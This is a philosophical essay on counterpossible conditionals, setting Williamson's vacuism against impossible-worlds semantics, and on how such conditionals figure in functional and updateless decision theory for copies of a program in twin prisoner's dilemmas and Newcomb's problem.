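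This gives the appeal to context some independent support, since we can often tell whether someone is trying to refute a claim without first knowing which conditionals they accept, but the appeal is not a full theory. Computability textbooks contain both a proof by reductio that the halting problem is undecidable and the counterfactuals Jenny discusses, about what else we could decide if we could decide it. So the rule "hold arithmetic fixed whenever you are doing mathematics" is too crude, and what we hold fixed can change from one page to the next. The textbooks also suggest that such changes can be smoother than Williamson allows.

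Huang and Wen's logic would make the problem worse if the supposition that there is a largest prime were logically consistent. The only worlds to consider under that supposition would then be classical ones, where nothing is both prime and not prime. The stronger of their two systems always supplies at least one such world, so step 3 would be false in that system. A non-vacuist who wants the proof to work with real counterfactuals needs worlds where contradictions are true.

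### From 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1

Someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you answer "11". Consider:

- If 5 + 7 were 13, you would have got that sum right.
- If 5 + 7 were 13, you would have got that sum wrong.

Someone asks you for 5 + 7, and you give an answer other than 12 or 13. If 5 + 7 were 13, it seems true that you would have got the sum wrong and false that you would have got it right. Williamson thinks such examples "tend to fall apart when thought through". He argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after subtracting 1 from both sides another eleven times, 0 would be 1. You gave 0 right answers, so you would have given 1, and you would have got the sum right after all. On his view, we prefer "wrong" only because the argument for it is shorter.

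Berto and his coauthors reply that Williamson's argument for "right" needs us to hold more facts fixed than the argument for "wrong" does. To conclude that you would have been wrong, we need only the question, your answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument needs all of these, plus the facts about taking 1 away and a link between the number of right answers and whether you got this one right, so it works in fewer contexts. Their 2018 paper calls the contexts where "right" is true a "superset" of those where "wrong" is true, and page 284 of the book repeats the word. It should be "subset", since it is the facts held fixed that form the superset.

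They also reply that Williamson begs the question. He treats every context as if it were a mathematical proof and so assumes that necessary truths never vary under a supposition, which is the point in dispute.

Williamson's best response is that his chain is just a simple reductio. Brogaard and Salerno object that he hasn't shown that the closest world where 5 + 7 is 13 obeys the rules his chain uses. He points out that no mathematician ever shows this about the world with a largest prime. This leaves the question of why context should justify the harder proof, about primes, but not his easier one.

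In the easy case, we are probably asking how you would have done, not trying to prove that 5 + 7 isn't 13. We also have a reason to drop the rule about taking 1 away. If we keep it, we reach 0 = 1. Adding 11 to each side of that gives 11 = 12, and adding 12 instead gives 12 = 13. Then 11 would be 13, and we would have lost the standard by which we mark your answer. Dropping the rule lets us keep the numbers distinct. But we have to judge for ourselves which parts of arithmetic matter more to the question, because the formal semantics doesn't determine this.

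### Why false counterpossibles might only seem false

Whales are by nature mammals, so a vacuist counts it as true both that if whales were fish, they would behave differently from how they actually do, and that if whales were fish, they would behave just the same. Williamson's explanation of why these seem incompatible is that we follow a heuristic of rejecting one of A □→ B and A □→ ¬B if we accept the other. The heuristic never misleads us when A is possible, because if both conditionals were true, A would counterfactually imply a contradiction, and nothing possible does that. But we don't check whether A is possible before using it. Having accepted that sick children would not have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle, we reject the claim that they would have.

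Williamson describes our thinking about an impossible supposition that implies both B and ¬B as a race, in which we accept whichever we derive first and stop looking. In his view, advocates of impossible worlds mistake this difference in how quickly we reach each conclusion for a difference in how close the worlds are.

Berto and his coauthors find this ad hoc, since the only evidence for the rule is the set of judgments that it is meant to explain away. They also give two pairs that don't fit:

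| Supposition | Consequents | How the pair seems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is raining and not raining | It would be raining / it would not be raining | Both true |
| It is raining and not raining | It would be Tuesday / it would not be Tuesday | Both false |

If we followed the rule, we wouldn't accept both members of a pair. The rule also wouldn't lead us to reject both, because we need to accept one before we can use it to reject the other. Finally, it's unclear why people who are asked whether the children would have cared would start by considering the sentence that they would not have.

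Williamson strengthened his account after reading this. He now derives the heuristic from a more basic *suppositional procedure*, in which we suppose A, assess B under that supposition, and give A □→ B the same assessment. We can then directly reject the claim that the children would have cared, without first accepting its opposite. The procedure also seems to handle the pairs about the weather, because under the supposition that it is raining and not raining, we can accept both conclusions about rain and have no grounds for either conclusion about Tuesday. The charge that his account is ad hoc is also weaker, since Williamson cites psychological evidence that people assess conditionals in general this way and treat pairs with opposite consequents as inconsistent.

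But Berto and his coauthors had already recommended a very similar procedure. They think we imagine Hobbes squaring the circle and find that the children don't care. So the two sides now largely agree about how we reach the judgment but disagree about whether it is correct.

Williamson argues that nobody can defend the procedure in every case. In the proof about primes, we reject "p! + 1 is both prime and composite" as absurd even under the supposition that p is the largest prime, but we accept the conditional. Sendłak's reply, *About the Basis for the Debate of Counterpossibles* (2019), treats this kind of inconsistency between non-vacuism and the heuristic that supposedly motivates it as Williamson's most important argument. The inconsistency shows that the procedure is fallible, but not that it fails in the Hobbes case, where nobody has derived anything about the children from the geometry.

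The heuristic looks less adequate in a case from intuitionistic logic. Brogaard and Salerno think it is false that if intuitionistic logic were the correct logic, excluded middle ("A or ¬A") would still be valid without restriction. Williamson's rule predicts this judgment. But a logician also has a good reason for it that holds up on reflection, namely that intuitionistic logic doesn't include excluded middle.

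Williamson could answer that a good reason isn't enough. "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" seems false, because no two consecutive numbers are multiples of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were as well, 3 would divide the difference, which is 1, and hence every number, including 290. The argument for the conditional is as good as the argument against it. In the intuitionistic case, however, it's hard to see what the matching argument would be, because it would have to rely on classical logic, which we are supposing to be incorrect.

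Others doubt the suppositional procedure itself. Nolan (2022), in *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, suggests that we work out what follows from a supposition by relying on conditionals we already accept. If so, the procedure can't be the source of our judgments about those conditionals. Berto, in *Williamson on Indicatives and Suppositional Heuristics*, questions whether the procedure is our main way of assessing ordinary "if" sentences without "would".

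### Hornless unicorns

Williamson supports his diagnosis by returning to the comparison with "Every golden mountain is a valley". He thinks a similar heuristic misleads us about "every". We accept "Every unicorn has a horn" and so reject "Every unicorn is hornless", though both are true on the standard logic. We reject "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs" in the same way.

Berto and his coauthors say Williamson's comparison with sentences about unicorns begs the question. Both sides agree that there are no unicorns, but they disagree about whether there are circumstances where Hobbes squares the circle. Berto and his coauthors also reject Williamson's picture of earlier logicians as confused about "every". Duns Scotus, Ockham and Buridan took "Every P is Q" to imply that some P is Q, so they counted all such sentences about unicorns as false. These logicians had precise theories, and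 they can't have been following Williamson's heuristic, on which people reject a sentence only after accepting its opposite.

The comparison does show that a sentence can still seem false after we have good reason to think it true. But with "every", we can find the mistake using steps that both sides accept. If it's false that every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs, then some dolphin in Oxford lacks them, but there are no dolphins in Oxford. The matching argument about Hobbes concludes that there is a world where he squares the circle and the children don't care, which the non-vacuist accepts, adding that this world is impossible.

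### Torza on heuristics and necessity

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, argues that the heuristic causes trouble for Williamson's own account of necessity. On that account, something is necessary if and only if it would be the case whatever were the case. Suppose we want to know whether it's necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus:

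1. We have to ask whether Hesperus would be Phosphorus under every supposition, including the supposition that it isn't.
2. We accept that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, it would not be Phosphorus.
3. So by the heuristic, we reject "If Hesperus were not Phosphorus, it would be Phosphorus."
4. We have found a supposition under which we don't think Hesperus would be Phosphorus. So we judge that the identity isn't necessary.

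The same reasoning applies to every necessary truth, so we would judge that nothing is necessary. Two other definitions of necessity in terms of counterfactuals give the same result. The argument doesn't assume that vacuism is true or false, so adjusting the logic of counterfactuals won't help.

Torza thinks the mistake is the assumption that we reject inconsistent pairs under every supposition. If we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. He proposes that we reject inconsistent pairs only under consistent suppositions. This stops the argument at step 3, so the suppositional procedure need not go wrong for counterpossibles. A vacuist can accept the proposal, because it allows us to accept both members of a pair when the antecedent is impossible.

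Whether the proposal works depends on what "consistent" means. If it means free of logical contradiction, then "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" looks consistent, and step 3 still goes through. If it means metaphysically possible, the proposal works, but we need to know whether the supposition is possible before we can apply the rule, and we were supposed to learn that from the counterfactuals. Perhaps we start by treating a supposition as consistent and stop when we notice a problem. This would preserve Williamson's explanation of why most people reject the claim that the children would have cared, since they don't think about whether circles can be squared, but it wouldn't explain why people who know the geometry still reject it. Williamson does not seem to have published a reply.

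Non-vacuists can keep a version of Williamson's account of necessity. Berto and his coauthors introduce a sentence ⊥ that is true at all impossible worlds and no possible ones. Given SIC, A is necessary if and only if ¬A □→ ⊥. Knowing that ⊥ is impossible takes some modal knowledge, but so does Williamson's version, since he has to know that contradictions can't be true. Non-vacuists can't use the definition Torza starts from, because even a necessary truth would fail under some suppositions, such as its own negation.

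## The twin prisoner's dilemma: supposing that one's own algorithm chose otherwise

In conversation, context can usually settle which facts still hold under an impossible supposition, but a program that chooses by working out the results of each option needs a definite answer, even for the options it will not take. Berto and Jago's twelfth chapter doesn't discuss decision theory, but others have connected it with counterpossibles. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) refers readers to Bjerring and to Brogaard and Salerno for ideas about counterpossibles. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024) lists the semantics of Berto and his coauthors among the accounts that decision theorists could use.

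### Two copies of one program

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each has to cooperate or defect without communicating, and each knows that the other is its copy. The payoffs to the first program are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
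| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to consider what its action would cause. Neither twin's action affects the other's, so the agent treats the probability p that its twin cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p on average and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so it defects. The twin does the same, and both get 1.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, compares the possible outputs of the algorithm that both programs run. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and get 2, and if it outputs "defect", both defect and get 1. The algorithm therefore outputs "cooperate". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) presents functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalisation of UDT, with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

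But the algorithm is a fixed mathematical function. If it outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it is impossible for it to output "defect" on that input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything but 7336. So "if this function output 'defect', the twin would defect" is a counterpossible, or what decision theorists call a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT".

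Evidential decision theory avoids counterfactuals altogether, and it also recommends cooperating, because cooperating is good evidence that the twin does too. However, Soares and Levinstein think it relies on too many correlations. In one of their examples, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether it does, writes to ask her for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true:

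- there are no termites and she will pay
- there are termites and she won't pay

She gets the letter. Paying would be good evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, even though it has no effect on whether there are termites. FDT recommends not paying. Its counterfactuals must therefore let the predictor's behaviour vary with the output of her algorithm while holding fixed whether there are termites.

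### The undefined "true" operator

Judea Pearl's *do* operator is a standard way for CDT to make such distinctions. It uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To suppose that an action is different, we change the value of its node, recompute everything downstream, and leave the rest unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a similar operator, *true*, that would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario where the sentence is true. FDT would then choose the action a that maximises

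E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

Here V is the agent's utility, E is its expected value, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and FDT(P, x) is the output of its decision function. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to define *true*. Instead they give the agent a graph G that covers logical as well as causal dependence, and apply *do* to the node for the function's output:

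E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In a graph for the twins, arrows run from the function's node to both actions, so setting that node to "defect" makes both twins defect, for a payoff of 1. The same method works for Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. With arrows from the function to both the action and the prediction, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

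All this depends on having the right graph, and nobody has a general method for constructing one. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. They also ask how to treat a program that never refers to the agent's algorithm but correlates with it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

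They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false. An agent that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do, and to consider choosing otherwise, it then has to suppose something it knows is impossible. Jenny's computability theorists are a better precedent, because they know that the validity problem is undecidable and still ask what else we could decide if it weren't.

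### What vacuous conditionals do to proof-based UDT

Soares and Fallenstein's other proposal needs no graph. Let A() be the agent's program and E() a program that computes the outcome from a full description of the environment, including the agent. Proof-based UDT works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome o, check for each action a whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if A() = a, then E() = o".
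3. Return the first action for which there is a proof.

This defines a good choice but isn't a practical method, since it would take an oracle to tell whether a proof exists. In the twins' case, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, so it looks for a proof of 2. It finds one for cooperating, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because the proof already accounts for the copy.

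Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find which action would be best for a program that always outputs Low. We can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't output Med. The "if" in step 2 is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false, so we can also prove "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med, which actually leads to 2.

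Material conditionals and counterfactuals differ, but a vacuist thinks both are true whenever the antecedent is impossible. If an agent used vacuist counterfactuals to compare the outputs of a fixed function, every output the function doesn't give would lead to every outcome, good or bad. A vacuist can fairly reply that decision theory should use some other tool, such as the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. But then counterfactuals can't help explain why the graph has the arrows it does.

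The procedure avoids the mistake when reasoning about itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that it doesn't take some action a. Arithmetic would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome, so the search would end there. Returning a would mean that arithmetic had proved a falsehood, so the procedure returns another action that arithmetic proves leads to the best outcome. Because it actually takes that action, it gets that outcome. If arithmetic doesn't rule out any action, no proof can rely on a false antecedent in this way.

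This neat result doesn't extend to environments that involve chance. There the agent would need probabilities conditional on A() = a, and when A() = a is false, its probability is zero.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) raises a similar problem about reductio proofs. If FDT's suppositions worked as they do in those proofs, we could suppose that FDT recommended taking both boxes and conclude that the closed box would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square. Berto and his coauthors can reply by appealing to context, since the agent isn't trying to refute the supposition, but we still have to say what the agent should hold fixed.

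The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, from 2025 or later, tries to use the contradictions as a solution. It points out that supposing that FDT gives some output leads to a contradiction only if FDT doesn't actually give it. So if we could detect and discard the contradictory suppositions, the remaining output would be the one FDT recommends. This seems circular, because FDT's output is supposed to depend on a comparison of the options. A program that always defected would pass the same test.

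### One supposition, two models

The semantics of Berto and his coauthors doesn't make every counterpossible vacuously true, but the agent can't learn from it which ones are false. The following pair of models, which does not come from the literature, illustrates this.

In both models there is one possible world, @, where the function f that both programs compute outputs "cooperate" and each program gets 2. Let D be the sentence "f outputs 'defect'", which is true at no possible world. The accessibility relation R_D leads from @ to a single impossible world:

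| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What f outputs there | Defect | Defect |
| What the first program does | Defects | Defects |
| What its twin does | Defects | Cooperates |
| Payoff to the first program | 1 | 3 |
| Better output, given 2 for cooperating | Cooperate | Defect |

In Model 1 it's true that if f output "defect", the first program would get 1, and false that it would get 3. In Model 2 it's the other way round. Both models satisfy all three constraints. R_D leads only to worlds where D is true. The constraint behind modus ponens is trivially satisfied, because D is true at no possible world. SIC doesn't apply, because it restricts only possible suppositions.

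Reading R_A as "the same, other things being equal, except that A is true" doesn't decide between the two models either. Model 1 preserves the fact that both programs do what f outputs and changes what the twin does, while Model 2 preserves what the twin does, so the twin no longer does what f outputs. FDT needs Model 1. Soares and Levinstein say that on any correct theory, copies of a function move in "subjunctive lock-step", so that if one had given a different output, the others would have too. We could add this as a constraint on R_D, and the semantics at least lets us do so without giving up classical logic at @. But the constraint would then explain why the agent should cooperate, and the impossible worlds would add little.

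Huang and Wen's logic would support some of the intermediate steps. If D counts as logically possible, only classical worlds matter. If both programs would also still do what f outputs, it follows that the twin would defect. But the logic also allows classical worlds where f outputs "defect" and the twin no longer follows f.

One practical reason to prefer Model 1 is that a program that used Model 2 to choose would defect, as would its copy, and each would get 1. (Then f wouldn't output "cooperate" in the first place.) This is a good reason for an engineer to build lock-step into a program, but it's less clear that it bears on whether the counterfactual is true. Schwarz makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, that how well agents do in the long run doesn't seem relevant to what an English conditional means.

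### From a different action to a different output

Suppose instead that the first program *acts* differently. Let B be "the first program's machine defects". B is possible, since the machine could have had a faulty chip or different software. D is still impossible, and under SIC a possible supposition never counterfactually implies an impossibility. So B □→ D is false, and B □→ ¬D is true because R_B leads only to possible worlds and D is false at all of them. If the machine had defected, f would still have output "cooperate", and the machine would have failed to follow it. So the agent can't argue that if it defected, f would have output "defect", and that its twin would therefore have defected too.

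SIC doesn't block the conditional from D to B. An FDT agent can avoid the conflict by always starting from the function's output, as the official formula does. Schwarz recommends this for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if supposing that the agent takes one box were the same as supposing that FDT recommends it. But if the closed box is in fact empty, we would naturally say in English that you would get nothing if you took only that box. Schwarz therefore thinks they should drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

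The other option is to give up SIC. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) considers this kind of change for a different problem. If acting otherwise would break a deterministic law, as Lewis thought, CDT gives distorted advice about bets on the laws. One of the paper's two solutions is to add impossible worlds. If you act differently in these worlds while the laws and the past stay the same, using them violates SIC, because you could have acted differently. Giving up SIC would be a substantial loss for Berto and his coauthors, who rely on it to keep ordinary reasoning valid when the supposition is possible.

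### Which algorithm is "my algorithm"?

Schwarz also asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition, since an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, and such agents are possible. Kocurek develops this by distinguishing two readings of "my algorithm". On the rigid reading, the phrase refers to the function I actually use, even when we are talking about other worlds, while on the non-rigid reading it refers to whichever function I use at the world in question. I could have used a different function, so "my algorithm outputs 'defect'" is false but possible on the non-rigid reading.

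Kocurek argues that the readings are equivalent only if an agent stays certain of which function it uses while supposing that its algorithm gives a different output. This assumption, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, violates SIC in much the same way as before. The agent supposes something possible, that its algorithm outputs "defect", and holds fixed that its algorithm is f, so it considers a world where f outputs "defect". Most people don't know what function they use, so the assumption rarely applies to them. It is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the kind FDT's developers had in mind.

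Kocurek thinks the non-rigid reading is arguably enough to get FDT's verdicts in the standard cases. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They objected that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent really uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently. Defenders of the non-rigid reading can reply that the predictor studies whatever agent is in front of her, so she would have made a different prediction if the agent had used a different function.

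The non-rigid reading works less well for twins. Suppose one company installed the same program on both machines. If mine had been different, the twin's probably would have been too, at least if the supposition extends back to the company's choice. But suppose two companies happened to write the same program independently. If mine had been different, the twin's would have stayed the same, and I would have got 3. FDT still recommends cooperating in this case, because Yudkowsky and Soares think that outputs can depend on a shared function without any shared cause. Their example is calculators on opposite sides of the universe. So the non-rigid reading removes the impossible supposition but fails to give FDT's recommendation in one of the cases that distinguish FDT from its rivals.

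Some people in online forums defend a related view, that if an agent had acted differently, it would have had different source code. This agrees with SIC. Others object that the most plausible world where the agent has different code may also differ in irrelevant ways, such as the size of the rewards, and that the agent could choose based on those differences.

### Probabilities at impossible worlds

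To calculate an expected utility, the agent needs probabilities for what would happen under each supposition. Schwarz argues that impossible suppositions break the rules of probability. If the agent supposes D, then D has probability 1. The agent should presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise it could not rule out 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic implies that f does not output "defect", and a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So ¬D also has probability 1, even though the probabilities of D and ¬D should add up to 1.

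This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from constraints on preferences, applies to FDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

Kocurek replies by separating the agent's "not" from the theorist's. The agent's negation, ¬A, is true at an impossible world whenever the agent's description of that world includes it. The theorist's negation, −A, is true at a world whenever A is not true there. D and ¬D can then both have probability 1, while −D has probability 0. The usual rules hold for the theorist's connectives, including the rule that the probabilities of D and −D add up to 1.

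This solves the formal problem. It fits the semantics of Berto and his coauthors well, because we can spread probability over impossible worlds as easily as over possible ones. But we also need each world to have a single payoff, and at an impossible world "the payoff is 1" and "the payoff is 3" can both be true. So FDT would have to exclude such worlds or assign each of them a value.

Schwarz has a further worry that Kocurek's reply doesn't address. Suppose FDT's output in Newcomb's problem were different. Would its output in some unrelated problem stay the same? If not, FDT may recommend an action in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of doing something else in the unrelated one.

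### Changing interpretations instead of worlds

Kocurek's last proposal doesn't use impossible worlds. When we suppose that intuitionistic logic is correct, we can reinterpret "not" and "or" as an intuitionist would, and then ask what is true at ordinary worlds under that interpretation. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak showed that for a simple language of counterfactuals, this approach gives the same logic as impossible worlds. It also suggests how we might come to know whether counterpossibles are true, since we already know how to reason with words used in unfamiliar ways.

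For the twins, we would interpret "f" as naming a function that outputs "defect". But reinterpreting a word doesn't change what a machine does. We still have to choose between a world where both machines defect and one where only the first does, which is another version of the choice between the two models. Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which interpretations are reasonable.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* makes this point with arithmetic. It grants that logics like Kocurek's can model counterpossibles, but doubts that this is enough for FDT, because "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" could mean many things. Perhaps addition has a single exception, "+" stands for subtraction, or "1048" names some other number. Or perhaps the symbols keep their meanings, and we can derive that no number equals itself. Similarly, supposing that FDT chose otherwise could mean that its output differs on one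 problem, or that it is a different procedure altogether.

Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings of worlds or graphs yield the most utility in typical situations. Programs that often played against their own copies would probably learn to treat the outputs as linked, since doing so yields 2 and treating them as unlinked yields 1. He would still prefer an account of how an agent *should* assess a counterpossible.

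A recent forum proposal drops counterpossibles entirely. The agent uses ordinary methods, such as comparing code and testing behaviour, to find processes that reliably match its own decisions. When it finds one that it can benefit from, it chooses on the assumption that its choice sets both its own output and the process's. Otherwise it follows causal decision theory. This could be a sensible way to build an agent, and it handles twins whose programs match by coincidence. But it still assumes that the two outputs move in lock-step, and a causal decision theorist will deny that a perfect match justifies this assumption.
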